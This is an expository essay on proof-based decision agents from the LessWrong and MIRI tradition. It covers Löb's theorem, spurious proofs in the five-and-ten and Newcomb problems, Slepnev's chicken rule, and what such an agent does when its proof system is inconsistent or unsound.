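# Agents that play chicken with their environment, and what an unsound proof system does to them

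## What is an agent that decides by proof?

A proof-based agent is an idealised computer program that chooses between actions by searching for mathematical proofs of their consequences. Decision theorists on the forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have studied such programs since about 2010, mostly to work out what it means for a deterministic program to have a choice. In December 2011, Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* described an agent whose first instruction is to immediately take any action that the proof system proves it will not take. Slepnev credited the idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself, and called it playing chicken with the universe. The instruction is a safeguard, but it is harmless only if it is never triggered. Whether it is triggered depends on how reliable the proof system is, and logicians distinguish several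 degrees of reliability.

Interest in these programs comes from Newcomb-like problems, where the environment depends on the output of the agent's algorithm as well as on the physical effects of its action. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, holds the twin's behaviour fixed while varying one's own. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defection and each program gets 1. Many decision theorists accept that verdict, but Soares and Fallenstein don't, because identical programs must act alike and mutual cooperation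 gives each program more than mutual defection. Wei Dai had already proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that the agent should treat its decision as settling the output of its own algorithm, and should count what follows for every program that runs that algorithm or an equivalent one. This became updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai left a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine", for the part that supplies beliefs about those consequences, and proof search is one way to fill it in.

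### Peano arithmetic and the box

A proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference, all so explicit that a machine can check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof. The usual choice for these agents is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A handful of its axioms govern zero, the step from a number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest, in the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, are instances of induction:

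φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x+1)] → ∀x φ(x)

PA has one such axiom for every formula φ, so it has infinitely many, though a machine can recognise each of them. Below, S is the agent's proof system, which is either PA or an extension of it, and S ⊢ φ means that S proves φ.

PA has symbols for numbers but none for proofs or programs. Kurt Gödel got around this by assigning code numbers to formulas and proofs. A computer can then check whether n is the code of a proof in S of the formula with code m, and PA has a formula for every relation between numbers that a computer can check. Putting "there is an n such that" in front of the formula for this relation, with the code of φ as m, gives an arithmetical sentence, written □φ, that is true exactly when S proves φ. The sentence □φ contains only the code number of φ, not φ itself. "Program A returns 5" can be translated into arithmetic in the same way, so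 a system about numbers can have theorems about what an agent does.

The box obeys three laws, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* labels P1 to P3:

- P1: if S ⊢ φ, then S ⊢ □φ.
- P2: S ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- P3: S ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because checking a finite proof is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any finite calculation. P2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. P3 is P1 stated as a theorem inside S, and proving it takes about a dozen tedious pages.

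If S is a sound proof system, every instance of □φ → φ is true: whatever S proves is so. But S cannot prove most of these instances, so the schema can't serve as a fourth law, and much of the trouble with proof-based agents comes from this.

### Consistent is less than sound

A system S is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥ (take it to be 0 = 1). In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence. The arithmetical sentence Con(S), short for ¬□⊥, expresses that S is consistent.

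A system is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness implies consistency, because ⊥ is false and a sound system therefore cannot prove it. Consistency does not imply soundness, and the standard counterexample rests on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In words, no consistent system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In symbols:

If S ⊬ ⊥, then S ⊬ ¬□⊥.

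PA and every extension of it that still counts as a proof system contain enough arithmetic. The theorem limits what S can prove about itself. It gives no reason to doubt PA, which ordinary set theory proves consistent.

Let T be the theory obtained by adding to PA the axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent". *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) shows that T is consistent if PA is. If T proved a contradiction, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. But T is unsound, because PA has no proof of 0 = 1 and the added axiom is therefore false.

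Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, and T can prove this. T therefore derives "T proves 0 = 1" from "PA proves 0 = 1". So T is consistent, but it proves that it is inconsistent. This does not lead to a contradiction, because the theorem only claims that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. For any particular number, such as 17 or a trillion, T proves that the number is not the code of such a proof, so no particular number is an example of what the theorem claims exists.

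With T as the proof system, then, □⊥ is a theorem and ⊥ is not. This cannot happen in a sound system, because if a sound system proves □φ, then □φ is true, so a proof of φ exists. The same argument works for any system that proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such checkable property". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weaker condition 1-consistency, and T does not meet it.

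Oxford University Press (2016) published a blog post on a consequence of examples like this one. Some consistent theories become inconsistent when we add the true statement that they are consistent, but stay consistent when we add the false statement that they are inconsistent. T is one of these theories because it already proves ¬Con(T), so adding Con(T) makes it contradictory.

### Löb's theorem

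Martin Löb proved in 1955 that S has □φ → φ as a theorem only where it has φ as a theorem anyway:

If S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if S proved "if there is a proof of φ, then φ" for every φ, it would prove every φ. This is surprising because the conditional seems to express only confidence in S, which one should be able to grant even when φ is false or undecided. The title of a LessWrong post summarizes the point: *Löb’s theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*.

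The proof resembles a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This derives the second half of the sentence from the first, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. In everyday language this is a paradox. Arithmetic has no formula for "true", but it has one for "provable", and replacing "true" with "provable" makes the argument valid if we add the premise □φ → φ.

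Suppose, then, that S ⊢ □φ → φ. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, yields a sentence ψ that S proves equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then φ":

S ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

From here the steps are short.

1. S ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). This applies P1 and P2 to the left-to-right half of the equivalence.
2. S ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by P2 again.
3. S ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because P3 supplies □□ψ whenever □ψ holds.
4. S ⊢ □ψ → φ, from the premise □φ → φ.
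5. S ⊢ ψ, because line 4 is exactly what ψ is equivalent to.
6. S ⊢ □ψ, by P1.
7. S ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥, and Michael Norrish derives it this way in his lecture notes on computability. If S proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, since anything follows from a false assumption. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove ⊥.

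The premise of Löb's theorem arises naturally for an agent that acts on proofs. If a proof of φ would lead the agent to act in a way that makes φ true, and S can verify this from the agent's source code, then S proves □φ → φ and hence, by Löb's theorem, φ.

### A universe with the agent inside it

In Slepnev's model, the universe is a computer program U that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. The agent is a program A, which U runs as part of its computation. A has access to the source code of both programs, and can refer to its own through a standard programming technique called quining. Nothing is random, so the action A returns and the number U returns are, in principle, already settled.

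A needs a way to find out what S proves. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (August 2010) had described an agent that searches through all proofs up to some maximum length. An ordinary computer could run this agent. Slepnev later objected that the maximum is arbitrary, because nothing in the universe program determines it. Removing the limit doesn't help by itself, since a search for a proof that doesn't exist goes on forever.

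The 2011 model therefore gives A a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that lists the proofs of S and stops at the first proof of a sentence φ will stop exactly when S proves φ. The device can therefore also serve as a provability oracle, which determines, for any sentence, whether S proves it. No real program can do this, because although a program can list the theorems of PA, none can decide for every sentence whether it will appear on the list.

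The oracle also lets A ask about sentences that concern A without causing an endless regress. Whether S proves a sentence is a fixed mathematical fact, and A never has to run a copy of itself to learn the answer. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that an oracle also removes the distinction between "a proof exists" and "A finds a proof".

Nobody can build this agent, but Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want a definition of choosing the best action, not a practical method for doing it. In a longer companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they argue that someone who cannot formally state what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice.

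Without any safeguard, the agent has just two steps:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first step can fail. If the universe has real randomness or is too complicated for S to analyse, there may be no provable u for some action. Slepnev's instruction for that case is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Benson-Tilsen avoids the case by assuming a transparent universe, in which S proves, for each action, that taking it implies the utility it actually yields.

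### Five dollars or ten

In the simplest interesting test, the agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its utility is the money it gets. If we call the two actions 5 and 10, the universe program U is one line long, since it returns whatever the agent A returns.

In the intended run, A queries the oracle about the action 5, asking whether S proves "A()=5 implies U()=0", "A()=5 implies U()=5" or "A()=5 implies U()=10". The oracle answers yes to the second, because that implication follows from the single line of U, whatever the code of A is. For the action 10, the oracle answers yes to "A()=10 implies U()=10" for the same reason. A compares the two utilities, 5 and 10, and returns the action 10, so U returns 10.

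The agent uses proofs because the universe may contain copies of it that do not look like it. Benson-Tilsen grants that for simple universes one could instead replace A by the constant 5, run the universe, do the same with 10, and compare the results. Newcomb's problem is a case with more than one copy. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box holds a thousand dollars in either case. In Slepnev's program the predictor runs A to make its prediction, so A appears in two places. Let 1 stand for taking the closed box alone and 2 for taking both. S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000", and the agent takes one box. If the predictor runs some other program, the results stay the same as long as S can prove that this program is equivalent to A, so the copies do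 not have to be marked in advance.

The result is the same in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein use a slight variant of the agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the one it is considering. It starts with 3, the payoff for exploiting the twin, but finds no proof that either action leads there, because the twin always makes the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2, so it cooperates.

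The agent relies on which implications it can prove because their truth alone is not enough to guide its choice. In logic, an implication such as "A()=5 implies U()=5" is true whenever its first half is false. Once the agent has taken the ten dollars, that implication is true, but so is "A()=5 implies U()=1,000,000". A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed how badly an agent can do on true statements alone. In the commenter's example, a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an adviser tells the agent that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent picks action 2 and gets 5. Both pieces of advice were true, the first because the agent never took action 1.

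The agent that asks for proofs has no such adviser, and in the five-and-ten universe the proofs it finds are the right ones. But the run succeeds only if S also proves no other implication about either action, or at least if the agent doesn't find one first. Neither step of the program ensures this, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a simple agent of this general kind that reliably takes the five dollars instead of the ten.

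## How can the agent argue itself into the worse action, and how does playing chicken stop it?

Suppose the two-step agent is in the five-and-ten universe and finds a proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" before it finds one of "A()=10 implies U()=10". It already has a proof of "A()=5 implies U()=5", so it compares 0 with 5 and takes the five dollars, as its program specifies. Everything S has proved is true, even though the ten-dollar bill was worth ten dollars, because the agent never took the ten and an implication with a false first half is true.

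"If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true of any agent that takes the five, because the agent doesn't take the ten. An agent that acts on a proof of this sentence takes the five, and so makes the sentence true. If the agent had taken the ten instead, the sentence would have been false, and a sound S would have had no proof of it. Both outcomes are consistent with S being sound, so soundness doesn't determine which one happens.

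Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, gives a version for Newcomb's problem. He imagines a contrived proof system that lists "A()=1 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" first. An agent that reads the list from the top takes both boxes, finds the closed one empty and gets 1,000 dollars, which makes both sentences true. To predict a proof-based agent's action, we therefore need to know something about the order in which it finds proofs, even when we are sure they are all valid.

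A valid proof of "if I do a, I get u" is spurious if the statement holds only because the agent does not do a. For S to have a spurious proof that taking the ten yields 0, it must also be able to prove A()≠10, because S proves from the code of U that taking the ten yields 10, and U cannot return both. This seems circular, since S can prove that the agent passes up the ten only if the agent's search goes wrong, and the search goes wrong only if S can prove that the agent passes up the ten. Even so, Löb's theorem can let S prove A()≠10.

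### A proof that the agent takes the five

Benson-Tilsen writes the argument out for PA. In the version below, S is the proof system and a star marks each of the two lines that need special attention.

1. S ⊢ A()=5 → U()=5
2. S ⊢ □(A()=5 → U()=5)
3. (∗) S ⊢ A finds the proof of "A()=5 → U()=5"
4. S ⊢ □(A()=5) → □(A()=5)
5. S ⊢ □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10)
6. S ⊢ □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0)
7. (∗) S ⊢ □(A()=5) → A finds the proof of "A()=10 → U()=0"
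8. S ⊢ □(A()=5) → A()=5
9. S ⊢ A()=5

Line 1 follows directly from the code of U, and line 2 follows from line 1 by P1. Line 3 adds that the agent's search finds this proof and that the agent uses it, so the agent assigns a value of 5 to the action 5.

Line 4 is trivial, but it introduces the assumption that S proves the agent takes the five, and the next four lines depend on it. Line 5 holds because S can prove that a program returns only one value. Line 6 holds because once S has proved A()≠10, it can prove that A()=10 implies anything. The 0 is arbitrary, and minus a million would work as well. By line 7, the agent finds this vacuous implication and values the action 10 at 0. It then compares 5 with 0 and takes the five, which is line 8.

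Line 8 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "A()=5". This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so S proves φ without assuming □φ. If S is sound, φ is true and the agent takes the five dollars.

The starred lines go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof and acts on it". This is a big step, because if S proves A()≠10, it also proves "A()=10 implies U()=u" for every u, including 10 and a million. Line 7 requires that the agent find the proof for u=0 before any of the others, and that S can prove it will. Benson-Tilsen notes that the starred steps cannot always be available. If they were, we could swap the two actions, derive A()=10 in the same way, and get a contradiction in PA.

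It's easy to build an agent for which lines 3 and 7 hold. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. For each action, the agent goes through the payoffs, asks the oracle whether S proves that the action implies the payoff, and stops at the first yes. For the action 5, it starts with the payoff 5. The oracle always answers yes, so line 3 holds. For the action 10, it starts with the payoff 0. If S proves A()=5, the oracle answers yes here too, so line 7 holds. S can verify both facts from the agent's code, so the derivation goes through and the agent takes the five. If we change only the order of the questions, so that the agent starts with the payoff 10 for the action 10, it takes the ten.

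According to Benson-Tilsen, the first of these agents goes wrong because it can prove too much about itself, in particular about the order of its own search, so more deductive power would not help it.

### A valid proof from a bad source

The agent can also fail when another program controls which proofs it sees. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and Nesov and another forum member, orthonormal, asked for a formal example. Slepnev supplied one in March 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem on its own. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

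```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
    else: return 10

def A(P):
    if P validly proves, for some action a and number u,
       that a pays u and no other action pays more:
        return a
    otherwise, decide in some other way
```

Q is the program that supplies the proof. Slepnev needs it because a statement about A(P) would have to include the proof P itself, so P cannot be long enough to contain one. A statement about A(Q()) only has to include the short program Q.

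Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5". X means that action 1 gives utility 5 and no other action gives more, so a valid proof of X makes A return 1. Q searches through the proofs of S and returns the first proof of X it finds. Quining lets Q and X refer to each other.

Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, A checks it, finds no fault and returns 1, and U returns 5. The first half of X is true because action 1 yielded 5. The second half is true because its condition is that the agent took a different action, which is false. So if X is provable, X is true. S can carry out this reasoning from the source code, so S ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem S ⊢ X. Q therefore does find a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

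Löb's theorem guarantees that Q stops. This is surprising, because Q's search would never end if X weren't a theorem, and X looks false to anyone who reads U. Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent cannot safely rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, since such arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

This can happen even if nobody designs Q maliciously. Slepnev imagines putting a long computation before the line that returns 10. The natural proof that the other action is better gets longer because it has to work through this computation. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch of the program, so it stays about as short as before. To save time, a proof searcher might start with the actions likely to have short proofs. That seems harmless, but the searcher may then find the spurious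 proof first. If the slow branch returns 0 instead of 10, the same searcher may pick the right action because of a spurious proof, so a good result doesn't show that the reasoning was sensible.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested detecting spurious proofs by comparing proof lengths. An implication would count as silly if its shortest proof is longer than a proof that its first half is false or that its second half is true. Slepnev replied that people had already proposed this, and that he could defeat such a criterion with Löbian traps by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

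In both examples of a spurious proof, S proves a theorem about what the agent will do. In the five-and-ten derivation, the theorem is A()=5. In Slepnev's example, X caps the payoff of every other action at 5 while the code of U sets it at 10, so S proves that the agent takes action 1. The chicken rule ensures that a sound S proves no such theorem.

### The chicken rule

If S proves that the agent will not take action a, the agent takes a at once. Slepnev's agent of December 2011 puts this check in front of the two steps of the unprotected agent:

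```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A()≠a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

The rule fires if the oracle answers yes to any question in the first loop. Otherwise, the agent goes on to the deliberation step, where it compares payoffs as before.

Nesov gave the history of the rule in a comment on the post. Members of a decision theory mailing list had been looking for conditions under which an agent without an oracle would find the intended proofs, and "sometime in April" Nesov came up with an explicit rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He wasn't sure that anyone had published a proof that used it. A few days before the December post, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the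 rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev called this account accurate.

The chicken rule is meant to keep the agent from proving what it will do. It would be bad advice for an agent that already had such a proof, since an agent that has just proved it won't jump off a bridge should not respond by jumping. Nesov calls the rule a diagonal step and compares it with the standard argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a universal predictor existed, we could write a program that computes the predictor's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, which would make the predictor wrong. A program can use the same trick against a more modest predictor, whose predictions are always correct but need not cover every program. That predictor then makes no prediction about the program. A sound proof system is a predictor of this kind, so it makes no prediction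 about an agent with the chicken rule. *Initial thoughts on dissolving couldness*, a later LessWrong post, similarly describes the agent as acting contrary to any fact it works out about its own behaviour, so that it can never work one out.

The rule blocks the derivation of A()=5 at line 8. Suppose the agent checks action 10 first, and assume again that S proves A()=5. Then S also proves A()≠10, so the rule makes the agent take the ten. S can verify this, so it now proves □(A()=5) → A()=10. It no longer proves □(A()=5) → A()=5, the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

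The rule still lets S prove the theorems that the agent needs. S proves "A()=10 implies U()=10" because this follows from the code of U, whatever A does. Nesov makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. To cooperate, the agent needs S to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which can remain provable even though "I cooperate" is not.

Another commenter on the 2011 post proposed dropping the chicken rule and having the agent disregard, in its final choice, any action that S proves it won't take. Someone replied that if S proves the modified agent takes some action, the agent takes it regardless of the consequences. They called this fatalist decision-making, because the agent asks what the laws of nature determine it will do when it should be asking what to do. A Löbian proof of A()=5 would be as damaging as before, since the agent would disregard the ten and take the five.

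### Newcomb's problem in two lemmas

Slepnev's post proves that the three-step agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The universe program is:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call to A is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. As before, 1 means taking only the closed box and 2 means taking both boxes.

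**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000".

The first of these follows from substituting 1 for A() in both places. The closed box then contains a million, and U returns its contents. With 2 in both places, the closed box is empty, and U returns 1,000 + 0. The proof uses the code of U but assumes only that A() gives the same answer each time U calls it.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action.

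Suppose S proved a different utility for action 1, say "A()=1 implies U()=42". By Lemma 1, S also proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". U returns a single number, so S can combine the two to prove by contradiction that A()≠1. The chicken rule then fires and the agent returns 1. This makes S's proof that A()≠1 a proof of a false statement, which is impossible if S is sound.

The agent may check the actions in either order. If S proved both A()≠1 and A()≠2, the agent would return whichever action it checked first, so S would have proved a false statement about that action.

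The rest follows from the two lemmas. S is sound, so the rule doesn't fire. In the deliberation step, the agent finds exactly one payoff for each action, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000.

Only Lemma 1 depends on the details of Newcomb's problem. The argument for Lemma 2 works in any universe where S can prove the correct payoff of each action from the code of U, including the five-and-ten universe. In that universe, a proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" would yield a proof of A()≠10, so the agent would take the ten and S would be unsound. Slepnev concludes more generally that the agent always returns the action that S proves to be optimal, if there is one. He regards this as a workable definition of optimal choice in a universe where everything is already determined. The oracle makes the definition possible because, in his words, it keeps determinism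 "just out of the formal system's reach".

Nesov shows that a version of the argument works without an oracle. Let L be the length of the longer of the two proofs in Lemma 1, and let the agent go through proofs in order of length. It will have found both natural proofs by the time it finishes length L, so a spurious proof can do harm only if it is no longer than L. Such a proof, combined with the natural proof for the same action, would give a proof only a little longer than 2L that the agent does not take that action. The agent therefore needs to apply the chicken rule only to proofs up to that length, which an ordinary computer can check in finite time.

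The drawback is that the programmer has to know L. A commenter added that the search limit is part of the agent's program, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent and increase L too. Nesov agreed that this was possible. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs never refer to A's code, but in general the programmer needs an upper bound on L that still holds when the limit is raised.

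### From "inconsistent" to "unsound"

The proof of Lemma 2 relies on S only in its last step, which assumes that S proves nothing false about the agent. Someone who studies the agent from outside can make this assumption, but S cannot prove it. Slepnev confirmed in a comment that S cannot even prove Lemma 2. The lemma claims that there are sentences S does not prove, which amounts to Con(S), and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent S cannot prove that.

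One reader found the whole result suspect because the post concludes that A()=1. Any system that can carry out the post's argument would then prove A()=1, and hence A()≠2, which should make the agent return 2. But the rule responds only to proofs in S, and the post's argument takes place in a stronger system. A commenter suggested that if S is PA, the argument probably works in ordinary set theory, which proves PA sound. An agent could also use set theory as its S, but then the person analysing it would have to assume that set theory is sound. So an outside observer can know that the agent will take one box, although the agent's own proof system cannot prove it.

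In the original version of his post, Slepnev assumed only that S was consistent, not that it was sound, because he claimed that S would be inconsistent if the rule fired. A reader called Misha objected with a case in which the agent checks action 2 before action 1. If S proves A()≠1, the rule fires and the agent returns 1, so S has proved a false sentence. For S to be inconsistent, it would also have to prove the true sentence A()=1, and it isn't clear that it can.

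To get A()=1 from the agent's code, S has to prove that the rule fires for action 1 and that it did not already fire for action 2. S can prove the first by P1, since it has a proof of A()≠1. The second is ¬□(A()≠2), the claim that S does not prove A()≠2. Like Lemma 2, this implies Con(S), so a consistent S can't prove it. S therefore can't derive a contradiction in the obvious way, and may have a false theorem about the agent that it can't refute.

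Slepnev agreed and changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" in the post. He guessed that he had made the mistake because soundness implies consistency. The correction makes the theorem weaker, because it now covers fewer proof systems. Misha's example was the theory T from above, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. Slepnev's original wording implied that an agent using T never has to act on the chicken rule. The corrected theorem doesn't cover T, because T is consistent but unsound.

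## What does the agent do when its proof system is inconsistent or unsound?

Slepnev's corrected theorem doesn't cover an agent with an unsound proof system, but such an agent is still a program, and we can work out what it returns. Take an agent with two actions that always checks a1 before a2:

```
def A():
    if S proves "A()≠a1": return a1
    if S proves "A()≠a2": return a2
    otherwise, find the payoff of each action and take the best
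```

The universe makes the right choice obvious, since a1 pays 10 and a2 costs a million:

```
def U():
    if A() == a1: return 10
    else: return -1000000
```

If S is PA and PA is sound, both checks fail. The agent moves to the deliberation step, finds 10 for a1 and −1,000,000 for a2, and takes a1. The three cases below change only S in the program. Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out what the agent does in the first two. The payoffs and the third case are new here and follow from the code and the laws of the box.

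### Case 1: S is inconsistent

An inconsistent S proves every sentence, including A()≠a1, so the oracle answers yes to the agent's first question and the agent returns a1.

The agent gets 10, the best available result, but only by luck, because the program stopped before the line that uses the payoffs. If a1's payoff were −1,000,000 and a2's were 10, the agent would still return a1.

Removing the chicken rule would not help. The agent would go straight to the deliberation step, where the oracle would also answer yes to every question, so the agent would assign each action whichever payoff it asked about first. When S proves everything, an agent that relies on S for its information can do well only by accident.

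### Case 2: S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency

Now let S be T, the consistent theory from before that adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. T proves its own inconsistency, and the agent's code turns this into a theorem about the agent:

1. S ⊢ □⊥
2. S ⊢ □(A()≠a1)
3. S ⊢ A()=a1
4. S ⊢ A()≠a2

Line 2 follows because S can prove that an inconsistent system proves everything. Line 3 follows from the code, since the agent returns a1 if S proves A()≠a1. Line 4 follows because the agent returns only one action.

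The agent first asks the oracle whether S proves A()≠a1. By line 2, S proves that S proves A()≠a1. But S is consistent and proves A()=a1, so it can't prove A()≠a1. The oracle reports what S really proves, so it answers no. The agent then asks whether S proves A()≠a2. It does, by line 4, so the agent returns a2 and loses a million.

Line 3 is false. S proves that the agent behaves as in case 1, and this proof causes the agent to do something else. The axiom that led to the mistake doesn't mention the agent or the payoffs.

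The commenter who gave this argument applied it to every consistent S that proves its own inconsistency. One step assumed that the agent has only two actions, and the commenter didn't know how to handle more, but the assumption is unnecessary. However many actions there are, S doesn't prove A()≠a1, because it is consistent and proves A()=a1. S also proves that the agent doesn't take any of the other actions, so an agent with a hundred actions takes the second one on its list.

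Line 3 depends on how S describes the oracle. In a comment, Slepnev noted that his proof for Newcomb's problem seems to need S to assume only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If S contained nothing else about the oracle, it could not derive line 3 from line 2, because no theorem would connect the oracle's answers with provability. The agent would then reach the deliberation step and take a1.

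This escape depends on leaving S ignorant of how one of the agent's own parts works. It isn't available for the agent that Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, defined as a formula of PA. There the box itself takes the place of the oracle, so PA can carry out the step to line 3 with no further assumptions. Below, S always contains a correct description of the oracle. (Even then, some other ways of searching for proofs avoid case 2.)

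### Case 3: an axiom that the agent never takes a2

Suppose a designer wants to be certain that the agent won't take a2. The designer has already shown that, if PA is sound, the agent takes a1 when PA is its proof system, so it looks true and useful to say that the agent never takes a2. The designer adds A()≠a2 to PA as an axiom and gives the agent the enlarged system as its new S. The agent's code now refers to S, and the new axiom in S refers to the agent's code. Quining makes this circular reference possible.

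The new agent takes a2, and if PA is sound, the proof is short. If the new axiom, A()≠a2, were true, adding it to a sound system would leave S sound, and the chicken rule would never fire. But the rule does fire, because S proves A()≠a2 in one line from the axiom. The axiom is therefore false, so the agent takes a2.

The designer mistakenly treated two programs as one. The original result was about an agent that uses PA, and changing S produced a different agent. Adding the sentence "the agent that uses PA never takes a2" would have been safe, because that sentence remains true. The designer instead added a sentence about the new agent, and adding that sentence made it false.

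A false axiom about the agent's own code does not make S inconsistent, even though S can reason about that code. To prove this, we only need to assume that PA is consistent.

The second check is certain to succeed, so the agent never reaches the deliberation step. It returns a1 if S proves A()≠a1, and otherwise returns a2. PA can verify this from the code:

PA ⊢ A()=a2 ↔ S does not prove A()≠a1.

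S is PA plus the axiom A()≠a2. So S proves A()≠a1 exactly when PA proves the conditional "if A()≠a2, then A()≠a1". PA also proves that the agent takes one of the two actions. If it doesn't take a2, it takes a1, so the conditional can only hold if the agent does take a2. PA therefore proves the conditional exactly when it proves A()=a2. If we write □_PA for provability in PA, as opposed to S, the equivalence becomes

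PA ⊢ A()=a2 ↔ ¬□_PA(A()=a2).

This makes "the agent takes a2" a Gödel sentence, a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability in PA. Suppose PA proved A()=a2. By P1 it would also prove □_PA(A()=a2), and by the equivalence it would then prove A()≠a2, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove A()=a2, which means that adding the axiom A()≠a2 can't produce a contradiction and S is consistent.

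The rest goes as in case 2. S proves A()=a1 because its axiom excludes the only alternative. Since S is consistent, it doesn't prove A()≠a1, so the oracle answers no to the first question. It answers yes to the second. The agent takes a2 and loses a million because of an axiom meant to prevent that loss.

The resemblance to case 2 is no coincidence. The proof of Gödel's second theorem in *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes a derivation, inside the theory, that if the theory is consistent then it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence. Here, that means PA proves that if PA is consistent, the agent takes a2. PA also proves the converse, because an inconsistent PA would prove A()=a2, and the equivalence above would then make A()=a2 false. So PA proves

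A()=a2 ↔ Con(PA).

The designer meant the axiom to rule out a bad action, but it is the negation of the left side, so PA proves it equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". The S of case 3 therefore has exactly the same theorems as the S of case 2.

The details differ if the axiom names the action that the agent checks first. Suppose the payoffs are swapped, so that a1 loses the agent a million, and the designer adds A()≠a1 to PA. The first check now succeeds at once, and the agent returns a1. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves A()=a1. S proves it too, which contradicts its axiom A()≠a1. S is therefore inconsistent, as in case 1, and the agent loses a million.

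The short proof from the soundness of PA works for every action on a list of any length. If an axiom forbids one of the actions the agent checks, the agent takes that action.

A designer who wants to rule out a2 can delete it from the program's list of actions. S then proves A()≠a2 from the code, and the theorem is true. This does no harm, because a proof that the agent won't take an action triggers the rule only if the program checks that action, and the program no longer checks a2.

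### Why the payoffs make no difference

In each of these cases, the agent returns an action before reaching the line that uses the payoffs. The action depends on the order of the checks and on what is wrong with S. The derivations would be the same if the 10 were a billion, or if the loss of a million were the loss of everything.

Correcting an ordinary mistake about payoffs can correct the agent's choice, but better information about payoffs doesn't help once the chicken rule fires. Suppose S contains a false description of U on which a2 yields 20, but proves nothing about what the agent will do. The agent then reaches the deliberation step, compares 10 with 20 and takes a2. This is a bad choice, but the agent made it by comparing payoffs, so correcting the 20 would correct it.

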